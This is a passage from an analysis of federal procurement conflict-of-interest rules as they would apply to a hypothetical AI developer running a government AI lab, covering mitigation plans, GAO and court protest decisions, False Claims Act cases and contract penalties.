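An agency could refuse on these grounds to let Firm A run the Lab. Firms B and C sell models too, so the same reasoning would rule them out and leave the Lab to a university, a nonprofit or a company outside the industry.

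### Northrop Grumman's sale of TASC

A company with two conflicting businesses can sell one of them. Subpart 9.5 does not mention this remedy, but strict limits on a company's other contracts can make a sale attractive.

On November 8, 2009, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman agreed to sell its advisory unit, TASC, for $1.65 billion in cash to a group led by the private equity firms General Atlantic and KKR. TASC had about 5,000 employees and expected revenue of $1.6 billion that year, according to Northrop Grumman (2009). It advised government agencies on technical systems while other parts of Northrop competed for the contracts to build and maintain them, as Washington Technology's *Northrop to sell TASC for $1.65 billion* (2009) explains.

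Congress had tightened the conflict rules for weapons programs that May, in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act. *Northrop's sale of business unit signals start of a divestiture trend* (Nextgov, 2009) reports that a company spokesman attributed the sale to the Act. Northrop's chief executive, Ronald Sugar, said the company wanted to "align quickly" with the new standards. But the finance chief, James Palmer, told analysts that Northrop had been preparing for a possible sale for more than a year because it expected its customers to demand a separation. Biesecker (2009) reported these remarks in Defense Daily and noted that L-3, another contractor with both kinds of business, was waiting for clearer rules. Nobody had ordered Northrop to sell, though it was evidently under pressure to do so.

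The choice of buyer also mattered, because a sale to another weapons maker would only have moved the conflict to that company. General Atlantic and KKR said they owned no company that focused primarily on technology services or platforms for the US government, according to the International Business Times.

Northrop had to accept less for TASC than the $2 billion people first expected. Its shareholders still seem to have lost little, because Northrop planned to use the $1.1 billion left after tax to buy back shares and expected the sale to leave its 2010 earnings per share unchanged.

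Firm A would not sell its model business to keep the Lab, but it might sell the subsidiary that runs the Lab. The buyer could not be Firm B, and staff at the Lab would have to give up their Firm A stock for the separation to work. Under the January 2025 proposal, if the government had to recognize a new contract holder, the contracting officer would first have to address that company's conflicts. In 1960, the Air Force avoided having to find a buyer by moving its missile advisers to the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation.

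The drawback of a sale for the government is that a separate company would gradually lose access to Firm A's engineers and methods, which may be why the government hired the firm.

### Limitations on future contracting

Under Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the normal remedy for a significant conflict is a limit on later contracts. The company does the current work but cannot compete for specified contracts afterwards. The solicitation must state whether bidders can negotiate the limit. The limit must end on a specific date or when an identifiable event occurs, so it could last until the agency awards the first production contract, or for the whole life of a system.

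The officer also has to decide how much the limit covers. In one of the regulation's examples, a company directs the engineering of a submarine's power plant. It may not supply turbines or propellers, but it may supply navigation equipment, because the limit applies to the power plant, not the whole submarine. Similarly, if the Lab wrote the requirements for a model that reads visa applications, the limit might cover only that model, and Firm A could still sell the same agency a coding assistant.

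The January 2025 proposal would require a limit on future work when a contract calls for subjective judgment and advice, and either the advice could create an unfair advantage or the hope of later work could bias it. The standard clause would also bind affiliates. Before award, the contracting officer would fill in the forbidden work and the end date. If the officer wrote "AI models" and "five years" for the Lab, Firm A would lose the whole federal market for its main product during that time. A narrower entry might cover any model that an agency bought with the Lab's advice, until the first contract for that model ended.

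This remedy deals only with future contracts. If agencies already use Firm A's model and the Lab has to test it next month, the existing sales still give Firm A a reason to want a good result.

### Giving conflicted tasks to someone else

An agency can keep the company and reassign only the conflicted tasks. The January 2025 proposal suggests using a subcontractor or team member that has no conflict, but warns that this reduces the risk only if the conflicted company has no influence over how that firm does the work. Two 2006 GAO decisions show how much analysis an agency must do before relying on this remedy.

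The Defense Information Systems Agency wanted engineers to advise the military on its use of the radio spectrum, which included tracing the causes of interference, checking equipment for problems and advising senior officials on spectrum policy. Alion Science and Technology and its predecessors had done this work for more than 40 years. In 2005 the agency chose a division of ITT Industries, which made military radios, radar and jamming equipment. ITT offered to pass tasks that posed a conflict of interest to subcontractors behind a firewall. The agency estimated that these tasks would make up at most 15 percent of the work and expected the actual share to be much lower. A single task area accounted for 12 of the 15 percentage points.

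Alion protested, and GAO agreed in *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (January 2006). The agency seemed to have looked only for tasks connected with the award of a contract. It therefore found no conflict in the work on interference, although ITT had admitted in its own plan that there would be one if it had to analyze its own product. GAO added that the same problem would arise with equipment made by a competitor or used by a customer. The agency had also decided that policy advice carried no risk of bias, even though ITT sold products that depended on access to particular frequencies. GAO told the agency to reconsider the extent of the conflicts and work out how using subcontractors would affect quality.

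The agency then did a much more thorough analysis. Its staff read ITT's annual reports, securities filings and marketing brochures, and listed the products, competitors and customers of each relevant division. They reviewed every project from the previous year of Alion's contract and found that those that would have created a conflict for ITT made up 29 percent of total spending. The agency raised this figure to 32 percent after Alion questioned its treatment of some projects. It also checked which subcontractors could do each type of conflicted work, and concluded that moving the work to them would have little effect on cost, timeliness or quality.

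Alion protested again and argued that no plan could deal with conflicts this widespread. GAO rejected the protest in September 2006, in a second decision also titled *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (2006). It did not object to the change from 29 to 32 percent because it did not consider such a projection "an exact science". But GAO said that the agency, not ITT, must review every task order for conflicts.

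The estimated share of conflicted work had more than doubled, yet GAO accepted the same basic remedy it had faulted in January. GAO evidently cared less about the size of the share than about whether the agency understood it. In the September decision, GAO did not discuss whether subcontractors that hoped for more business from ITT would criticize its products freely. An agency could avoid that problem at the Lab by hiring the replacement under a separate contract, so that Firm A neither chose nor paid it.

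### Firewalls and government review

A firewall limits who inside the conflicted company can see certain information, but it leaves the company in charge of the work. Under the January 2025 proposal, officers should not accept a firewall as the only measure against impaired objectivity when the risk to the agency could be significant. That surely applies to testing Firm A's models at the Lab.

When one bidder has unequal access to information, an officer could share that information with every bidder instead. The bidders must get it early enough to use it, and if it belongs to another company, the proposal requires that company's permission. Firm B would be very unlikely to agree to share its model's weaknesses with Firm C.

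Government review depends on what officials can check. In the Nortel case, the Drug Enforcement Administration relied on its staff's final authority but could not explain how those staff would detect bias. At the Lab, officials could repeat a random 5 percent of the tests on government computers. This would probably expose invented scores, but it would be less likely to reveal that the testers had given up too early on Firm A's model, unless the officials had the skill to search for longer themselves.

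### Accepting the risk and waiving the rules

The January 2025 proposal would let an officer accept a risk of impaired objectivity only if the risk was both manageable and worth taking. A risk would be manageable if mitigation reduced it to a minimal level or if the agency had enough oversight to control what remained. The officer would have to describe the conflict in the contract file and explain why accepting the risk served the government. An agency could require a higher official to approve the decision.

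An agency can waive the conflict rule for a serious conflict of any kind if applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. Each agency chooses which senior official decides, and at the Labor Department it is the senior procurement executive. Under the department's *Subpart 2909.5*, a waiver request must include an analysis of the benefits and drawbacks for the government and possible bidders, and the reasons the agency cannot avoid, neutralize or mitigate the conflict.

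The January 2025 proposal would require similar explanations at every agency and forbid waivers that cover a whole class of contracts. An agency would need a new waiver, with new reasons, for each purchase from Firm A. The documents would go into the contract file, but neither Subpart 9.5 nor the proposal requires the agency to publish them, so Firms B and C might not know what the agency had decided.

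Both remedies would be awkward if the Lab were an FFRDC, because an FFRDC must be free from conflicts and an official who accepts or waives a conflict admits that one exists.

### How a mitigation plan is made

Subpart 9.5 allows mitigation but does not explain how to write a plan. The January 2025 proposal gives a fairly full procedure. According to the proposal, the Defense and Homeland Security departments already had similar requirements.

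Firm A would first have to disclose its relevant financial and other interests from the past 12 months, its present ones, and any it was planning. It would name the clients and describe what it did for them. Planned interests could include an unannounced model, so Firm A would want the government to keep the list confidential. If something changed before award, Firm A would have five days to report it.

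The contracting officer then compares these interests with the work. Under the proposal, the officer considers how much judgment the contract requires, whether the conflict would arise once or twice or throughout the contract, how well the agency could oversee the work, and how much a biased answer would harm the agency's mission. This comparison works best task by task, because a lab can have a serious conflict in one project and none in the next. If the officer suspected that Firm A had left something out, the officer could consult other sources, such as websites and shareholder reports, as the agency did in the Alion case.

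Firm A proposes measures for each conflict and negotiates them with the officer. These negotiations do not normally count as "discussions", the formal stage of a competition in which bidders can revise their offers. But if the negotiations change Firm A's technical proposal or its costs, the officer must either open or reopen discussions or drop Firm A from the competition. Moving a large share of the Lab's work to someone else would almost certainly change both, so Firm A should raise the matter early.

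Once the officer approves the plan, it becomes an attachment to the contract, and Firm A is legally bound to follow it. The firm must propose an update within 30 days if its legal structure, subcontractors, management or ownership change in a way that affects the plan, or if the government changes the work.

A new product is not on that list. If Firm A launched a model for hospitals while the Lab was testing such models, another clause would require Firm A to disclose the new interest within five days, but the plan would not automatically change. Both sides must agree to any revision, so Firm A could refuse a stricter one. The original plan should therefore specify what happens when Firm A enters a new market. For example, it could require the Lab to stop testing products of that type until the officer has reviewed the conflict.

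### A plan for Firm A

Suppose the Lab has a budget of $1 billion a year and spends $500 million on training research, $200 million on testing models, $80 million on setting requirements, $70 million on buying advice and $150 million on support for agencies that use AI. The table splits three of these amounts because only part of the work they fund has a serious conflict of interest.

| Work | Budget (millions) | Main conflict | Remedy | Firm A keeps (millions) |
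|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training research | $500 | Unequal access to methods that work | Firewall; the government publishes or licenses the results | $500 |
| Testing commercial models | $150 | Impaired objectivity; access to rivals' secrets | Move to another organization | $0 |
| Testing models that the Lab trained | $50 | Impaired objectivity, because the Lab reviews its own work | Officials repeat a sample of the tests | $50 |
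| Requirements for models that agencies will buy | $60 | Biased ground rules | Move to agency staff or another organization | $0 |
| Requirements for systems that the Lab designs | $20 | Biased ground rules, though the exception for development work may apply | Officials review each draft and show it to other bidders | $20 |
| Buying advice | $70 | All three | Move to another organization | $0 |
| Support: finding faults and recommending models | $30 | Impaired objectivity | Move to another organization | $0 |
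| Support: training users and maintaining software | $120 | Unequal access to agencies' usage records | Firewall | $120 |
| Total | $1,000 | | | $690 |

Firm A keeps 69 percent of the work and gives up $310 million. Part of the user support work resembles ITT's work on interference. When an agency's system fails, somebody has to decide whether Firm B's model or the agency's software caused the problem, and Firm A would gain if Firm B's model were blamed.

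Firm A could keep the $60 million of work on requirements if it accepted a limitation on future contracting, but it would probably refuse. The $50 million fee assumed earlier is 5 percent of this budget. At that rate, the requirements work would earn Firm A $3 million a year, much less than it could make from one large sale. All the work it gives up would earn $15.5 million. Moving the conflicted tasks to a replacement therefore costs Firm A little, while the government bears most of the risk that the replacement will do them badly.

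The contract would also need to name the replacements before work began and forbid Firm A from directing their staff or editing their reports. An official would review each new assignment for conflicts before anyone at the Lab started it.

The plan is weakest on training research, which accounts for half the budget, because neither a firewall nor publication can make Firm A's researchers forget what they learned.

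The division of the budget could easily be wrong, too. The estimated share of ITT's work that was conflicted rose from 15 percent to 32 percent on closer study. If the Lab's rose by the same proportion, it would go from 31 percent to about 66 percent, and Firm A would keep only about $340 million.

### When testing cannot be separated from research

The plan depends on another organization testing commercial models while Firm A does the training research, but it may not be possible to separate the two. To learn whether a new training method makes models safer, researchers might have to compare its results with those of the best commercial models every week. The testers might also need experimental models from the training team to use in their attacks, and might learn what to look for by watching a model develop.

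Suppose $200 million of the training research has to stay with the people who test commercial models. If the agency moves both, Firm A's share falls from $690 million to $490 million, slightly less than half the budget. If all $500 million of the research had to move, the $50 million of tests on the Lab's own models would go too. Firm A would then keep only $140 million, almost all of it for user support, and it would no longer make sense to call it the operator.

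The agency could instead leave the testing of commercial models at the Lab, which would raise Firm A's share to $840 million. Of this, $150 million would be for work in which Firm A judged its own products and its competitors'. That risk would hardly count as manageable when officials use the results to make national security decisions. The agency would need a waiver and should be prepared to explain why it chose an operator with this conflict.

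A better solution might be to reverse the roles. A university or nonprofit could run the Lab, keep the testing together with the research that depends on it, and hire Firm A for the $300 million of training research that can be done separately. Firm A would still learn useful methods, but it would not decide how the Lab tested Firm A's models.

### Who could take the removed work

Agencies could take back some of the work. Under the FAR, they should already normally write their own work statements. An agency with a few engineers who understood AI could probably take over much of the $60 million of work on requirements, but testing needs specialists and large computers.

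Firm B has both, but it would have the same conflict as Firm A, with its own model to promote and a competitor to mark down. Having Firms B and C test Firm A's model together would not balance this, because both would gain from a low score. Rivals could still suggest weaknesses for someone else to investigate.

A nonprofit with no money from AI developers would be a much better choice, but it might not be able to do enough work soon enough. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center at Carnegie Mellon University, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. The commercial testing in the plan would cost $150 million, which is more than that institute's entire annual budget. New centers also take time to set up. The government announced its cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded MITRE the contract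 to run it in September 2014, about 17 months later. AI developers might release several generations of models in that time. The agency should start setting up a replacement well before it hires Firm A, or use existing centers for the first two years.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models and sells none. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8. The testing removed from Firm A would cost 15 times CAISSI's annual budget. The agency could transfer the money along with the work, but CAISSI would still have to hire under federal pay limits.

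CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director lost the job in April 2026 within days of starting, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute was running CAISSI in November. By then it had stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and members of Congress had asked why.

The same story raised doubts about the center's independence. Two former officials said the White House had recently become involved in the center's work and that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber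 director. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

Unlike Firm A, CAISSI would not profit if Firm B failed a test, and Subpart 9.5 would not apply to CAISSI because it is a government office, not a contractor. But an administration can have reasons to favor or punish a particular AI company, and none of the remedies in the table was designed for that. Firm B would also find it hard to challenge a bad result from a center that did not publish its work.

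The removed testing would therefore be safer with a nonprofit that reported to the agency and published its methods and results, except for classified details. CAISSI could repeat some of the tests as a check. This would need far less money, and neither body would be the only one judging a model.

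## How breaches are found and punished

A mitigation plan protects the government only if someone notices when the company breaks it and the penalty is worth avoiding. Before award, a conflict is usually found because the bidder discloses it, the contracting officer discovers it or a competitor complains. After award, rivals often have no reason to look because they are no longer competing for the contract, so the government depends more on reports from the company and the people inside it.

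### How conflicts come to light before award

Under the January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register, the contracting officer could rely on a bidder's disclosure unless other information contradicted it. The officer could easily find Firm A's main conflict, since its model sales are well known, but would have more trouble discovering its unannounced products.

A competitor can protest to the agency, GAO or the US Court of Federal Claims. GAO decides a protest within 100 days, and the agency normally has to suspend the contract in the meantime. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always follow its recommendations. A company that dislikes the result can still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and appeals from there go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

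Like GAO, the courts ask only whether the contracting officer's decision about a conflict was reasonable. Three Federal Circuit rulings show how much discretion this standard gives the officer.

### The Axiom decision

In 2006 the office that runs TRICARE, the military's health program, chose Lockheed Martin to help manage its purchasing. Axiom Resource Management, which held the existing contract, protested to GAO three times. After each of the first two protests, the contracting officer reexamined Lockheed's conflict of interest. He concluded that Lockheed might learn things that would help it bid for later contracts to provide health care. The agency barred Lockheed from those contracts and accepted its mitigation plan, and GAO rejected the third protest.

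Axiom then won in the Court of Federal Claims. The trial judge had lost confidence in the officer and wanted Army auditors to report to the court every year on whether Lockheed was following the plan. The government preferred losing the contract to accepting that reporting, so the judge blocked the contract's renewal.

Judge Prost reversed that decision for the Federal Circuit in *Axiom Resource Management, Inc. v. United States* (2009). The trial judge should have asked only whether the officer had acted reasonably, and should have checked whether the agency's own record was enough before admitting new declarations from two former officials. Prost doubted that a court should ever interfere with a contract just because it suspects the officer cannot be trusted. She also accepted that the officer could wait to address some conflicts until Lockheed bid for the later contracts.

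A court is therefore unlikely to supervise Firm A's firewall at Firm B's request, even if the officer approved a reasonable plan and then neglected it.

### The PAI decision

The second case concerned DOE's Office of Secure Transportation, which moves nuclear weapons and materials around the country. In 2008 it planned a support contract worth up to $95 million. Before the final solicitation, one company complained that anyone who teamed with the existing contractor, Wackenhut, would have inside information. DOE considered the complaint premature, but it published Wackenhut's old contract and a year's labor hours for each type of work.

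Innovative Technology Partnerships won the DOE contract, with Wackenhut as its subcontractor. After a losing bidder protested to GAO, DOE agreed to look again. The contracting officer found that the winner's own information went out of date quickly. The officer also found that Wackenhut's information was irrelevant to two of the three sample tasks in the solicitation, and that DOE had told all the bidders enough to offset any advantage on the third.

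In *PAI Corporation v. United States* (2010), Judge Gajarsa ruled against PAI, a losing bidder. He held that contracting officers have "considerable discretion" to decide which conflicts are significant enough to need mitigation and a written analysis. To overturn such a decision, a protester must identify "hard facts", not just suspect a conflict.

Gajarsa defined a significant conflict as one that gives a bidder a substantial and unfair competitive advantage. That definition suited a dispute about inside information, but it fits the Lab less well, because a biased safety report can do great harm without helping anyone win a contract. Under the January 2025 proposal, an officer who saw no likely conflict would at least have to document that in the contract file.

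### The Turner decision

The Army hired a joint venture to write the technical requirements for a new hospital at Fort Benning and help review the bids. AECOM, a large engineering company, owned one member of the venture. In September 2009 Turner Construction won the $333 million contract to build the hospital. Its design subcontractor, Ellerbe Becket, was to do about 1.5 percent of the work.

AECOM had been negotiating on and off to buy Ellerbe Becket. The talks broke down in November 2008, a month before the consultants gave the Army their first draft, and resumed in May 2009 after the requirements were finished. In July an AECOM executive told the contracting officer about a possible conflict and withdrew from the review, but he did not name the companies because the talks were confidential. AECOM announced the purchase in October, and both losing bidders protested.

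The officer then gathered 42 declarations, wrote a 150-page report and concluded that no conflict had existed before the award. GAO nevertheless upheld one of the protests in *B.L. Harbert-Brasfield & Gorrie, JV* (2010), reasoning that AECOM had shown no effective system for keeping useful information from Ellerbe Becket. GAO recommended a new competition without Turner, and the Army ended Turner's contract.

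Turner sued, and the Court of Federal Claims ordered the Army to restore the contract. In July 2011, Judge Prost upheld that order for the Federal Circuit in *Turner Construction Co., Inc. v. United States*. GAO had found only that people might have had access to unidentified information. The officer had identified the information and found that it gave no competitive advantage and that all the bidders had received it. The court held that GAO's recommendation was irrational, so the Army had acted unlawfully by following it.

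### What counts as hard facts

Hard facts must be specific, but they do not have to prove that anyone cheated. Prost accepted that they can show a potential conflict. If Firm B complains that Firm A's bid was suspiciously close to its own, that is only an inference. An access log showing that Firm A's pricing manager opened the Lab's cost estimate for Firm B's model a week before bids were due would be a hard fact. Firm A would probably control that log, which is another reason to require copies for the government.

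Impaired objectivity would be easier to show. Nobody could dispute that the Lab tests Firm A's products, so the argument would be about whether the conflict was significant and whether the mitigation plan was good enough. The officer has considerable discretion on both points.

The officer can also investigate after the award. In *Turner Construction Co., Inc. v. United States* (2010), Judge Futey, who heard the case in the lower court, explained that otherwise a losing bidder could raise a conflict for the first time after the award and then object that the officer had not examined it earlier. But an officer defending a finished award has an obvious reason to conclude that nothing was wrong.

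An agency can still lose a protest if its contracting officer ignores important facts. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Sustains Organizational Conflict of Interest Protest of Veterans Affairs Task Order* (2016) describes a protest that GAO upheld nearly five years after the Turner ruling. The Department of Veterans Affairs had awarded work to Booz Allen Hamilton without adequately considering the firm's related tasks in the same program.

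### Why a protest may do little about the Lab

All these disputes began with a company that had lost a competition. The Court of Federal Claims can hear a protest only from an "interested party", an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the result. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit applied this rule strictly. It held that Percipient.ai, an AI company that makes software for analyzing images, could not challenge how an intelligence agency was handling a contract, because the company was not a bidder and hoped to supply its software as a subcontractor. GAO has a similar test, and a company usually must protest there within ten days of learning of a problem.

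Firm B could protest the award of the Lab contract if it had bid, but it might have stayed out of the competition to avoid restrictions on its own model sales. The contract could then run for five years without another award to protest. If the Lab wrote a slanted safety report in year three, GAO would treat the matter as contract administration, which it does not review.

Firm B would still have some options in year three:

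- Protest a later purchase. If an agency used the Lab's advice to choose Firm A's model over Firm B's, Firm B could challenge that award. This is the kind of later decision to which the Axiom ruling postponed some conflicts, but the January 2025 proposal would exempt purchases of commercial products.
- Protest an expansion of the Lab contract. If DOE added work far outside the original terms, Firm B could argue that DOE should have held a competition for it.
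- Complain to the contracting officer, DOE's inspector general or Congress. Any of them could investigate, but none would have to.
- Sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, if it had evidence that Firm A had knowingly hidden a conflict.

A waiver would weaken a protest further. When an agency has waived a conflict, GAO generally checks only whether the right official signed the waiver and followed the required procedure, not whether the waiver was wise. An agency can grant a waiver even after a competitor has protested, so Firm B could prove a serious conflict and still lose on that point.

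### How conflicts come to light after award

DOE's model conflict clause requires a contractor to disclose promptly any change in the facts it reported before award. DOE may respond by ending the contract, but concealing a change is riskier because it can count as default. Firm A might still be tempted to decide that a new product was not a relevant change.

Contractors also have a separate duty to report fraud. Since November 2008, they have had to disclose credible evidence of False Claims Act violations connected with their contracts, according to *DC Circuit's Civil False Claims Act Decision Provides Clarity for Government Contractors* (Mondaq). Companies do sometimes report themselves. *Defense Contractor SAIC Pays $5.98 Million to Settle False Claims Act Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, 2020) describes an investigation that began when the contractor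 disclosed irregularities in how it had charged for employees' time. But incorrect time charges are easier to recognize than a test that ended too early.

Auditors and inspectors general have a similar difficulty. They can compare staff lists, follow payments to affiliates and read access logs, but they would need expert help to judge whether the Lab had tested Firm A's model hard enough.

The Lab's own testers would be best placed to know about a breach. The Department of Energy requires contractors at its sites to follow its program for protecting employees who report wrongdoing. The False Claims Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. POGO's *SAIC Fraud Case Leaves Whistleblower Unsettled* reports that a whistleblower named Ferner received $977,500 from a $5.75 million settlement, or 17 percent. A tester at the Lab who hoped to return to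 Firm A, or who still owned its stock, would have a lot to lose by speaking up.

### The Science Applications case

Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, plus a penalty for each false claim. The government used the Act against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials.

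Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) signed contracts with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1992 and 1999 that required it to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. It repeatedly certified that it had none. At an open NRC meeting in October 1999, a member of the public alleged that SAIC was also working for companies with an interest in recycling radioactive material. When the NRC asked about this, SAIC disclosed contracts with British Nuclear Fuels and Bechtel Jacobs. The NRC stopped the work, and the two sides agreed to end the 1999 contract at no cost.

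The government then sued. It alleged, among other things, that a SAIC employee had copied material from a report for the NRC into one for Bechtel Jacobs, and that a SAIC vice president who worked on the NRC project was on the board of a recycling trade association. SAIC replied that its outside work was at a DOE site, which the NRC did not regulate. The government answered that the materials would come under NRC rules once they left the site.

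In 2008 a jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims and made 17 false statements. It awarded $78 for the breach of contract and set the damages for the false claims at about $1.97 million, the full amount the NRC had paid on them. The court tripled the false-claims damages and added $577,500 in penalties, which brought the judgment to about $6.5 million.

In December 2010 Judge Tatel (2010) gave the government a partial victory in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation*. He rejected SAIC's argument that its invoices could not be false, because they did not mention conflicts and the contract did not make payment depend on avoiding them. He reasoned that if a company agrees to supply 91-octane gasoline and knowingly delivers 87-octane, its bill is false even if the invoice form requires only the number of gallons. The NRC had similarly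 paid for advice free from conflicts. The government had to prove that the absence of conflicts mattered to its decision to pay, and that SAIC knew it did.

But the court threw out the False Claims Act verdict and ordered further proceedings, leaving the $78 award in place. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that it could add together what different employees knew, so it could have found SAIC liable even if no single person knew about both the NRC contract and the conflicting work. The instructions on damages were also wrong, because the jury should have subtracted any value SAIC's advice had to the government.

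In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Judge Roberts (2013) refused to decide the case without another trial because the two sides still disagreed about what SAIC had known, whether its claims were false and how much the government had lost. There was no second trial. Knauth (2014) reported in *SAIC Spinoff Co. Pays $1.5M To End Long-Running FCA Case* that SAIC, by then renamed Leidos, agreed in October 2014 to pay $1.5 million. ENR's *SAIC Pays $1.5 Million to Resolve Conflict of Interest Lawsuit* reported that the settlement involved no determination of liability.

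SAIC settled for less than a quarter of the original judgment, 15 years after the meeting where the conflict came to light. POGO, a watchdog group, complains that the government often settles with contractors for far too little. The case may have harmed SAIC beyond the settlement, since Knauth writes that it contributed to the company's split in 2012.

### Could the same law reach Firm A?

A good firewall could make it harder to prove that Firm A knew about a conflict. The Lab's managers might not know that Firm A was about to launch a model for hospitals, and the product team might not know that the Lab was testing such models. Under the SAIC ruling, the government could not combine what the two groups knew. It would have to show that at least one person knew enough, or that Firm A had deliberately or recklessly avoided finding out. The Lab contract could prevent this problem by requiring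 one compliance officer to see the lists of both planned products and planned tests.

The government's knowledge could also be a defense. In its 2016 Escobar decision, the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying in full despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation did not matter to its decision to pay. DOE would have known from the beginning that Firm A sold models, so a suit would need to concern something Firm A had hidden, such as an order to testers to treat its product leniently.

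Even a successful suit might not hurt Firm A much. Suppose DOE pays $150 million for a year of model testing, and a jury decides that the biased reports were worth only $90 million. DOE's loss is $60 million, and triple damages come to $180 million. That is about a tenth of the $1.75 billion Firm A would gain if the reports raised its value by 0.1 percent.

### Penalties under the contract

DOE can act without going to court first. The table shows its main options, using the $50 million annual fee assumed earlier.

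| Remedy | When DOE could use it | Cost to Firm A |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fee | After a poor yearly performance rating, if the rating covers conflicts | At most $50 million a year |
| Termination for convenience | Whenever ending the contract serves the government's interest | Future fees, though DOE pays for work already done |
| Termination for default | After a serious breach, such as hiding a known conflict | Future fees, and a record that could count against later bids |
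| Bar from related contracts | After a breach or a failure to disclose | Model sales connected with the Lab's work |
| Debarment | After fraud or another serious offense | New contracts across the government, normally for up to three years |

Debarment does not automatically end existing contracts, so Firm A could be barred from selling a model to any agency while it continued to run the Lab.

### Would the government really end the contract?

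Officials would have good reasons to hesitate before ending Firm A's contract. The Lab's experiments might run for months, and many of its engineers would have come from Firm A and might go back. If the Lab's software depended on Firm A's models, a new operator could take over a lab that barely worked. The obvious replacements, Firms B and C, would have the same conflict. The SAIC contract was easier to end because the NRC was buying reports worth a few million dollars and could manage without the next one. Knowing this, Firm A might conclude that DOE would accept an apology and a revised plan.

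However, DOE has removed a lab operator before. In May 1997 it announced that it would end Associated Universities' contract to run Brookhaven National Laboratory, after radioactive tritium from a reactor's fuel pool had leaked into the groundwater. Associated Universities had run the lab for 50 years. A new operator took over ten months later, and most of the staff stayed. Because the government owns such labs, it can replace the operator without setting up a new lab. The government has also been willing to cut off an AI developer, though a judge later overturned the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic.

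However, Brookhaven's operator did not sell the lab its main research tool, and its scientists were not waiting to return to a parent company. The threat to remove Firm A would probably be credible after a public scandal, when keeping the company would embarrass officials more than replacing it, but much less credible after a few lenient tests. For a small breach like that, a bar on related sales seems the better penalty, because Firm A would lose some of the business it had tried to protect while the Lab kept running.

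DOE could make the larger threat more believable by preparing for it in the original contract. The Lab's staff could work for a separate subsidiary, so their jobs would pass to the next operator. The contract could also require the Lab to run without Firm A's models for one week each year, which would show officials what they would lose if the company left.
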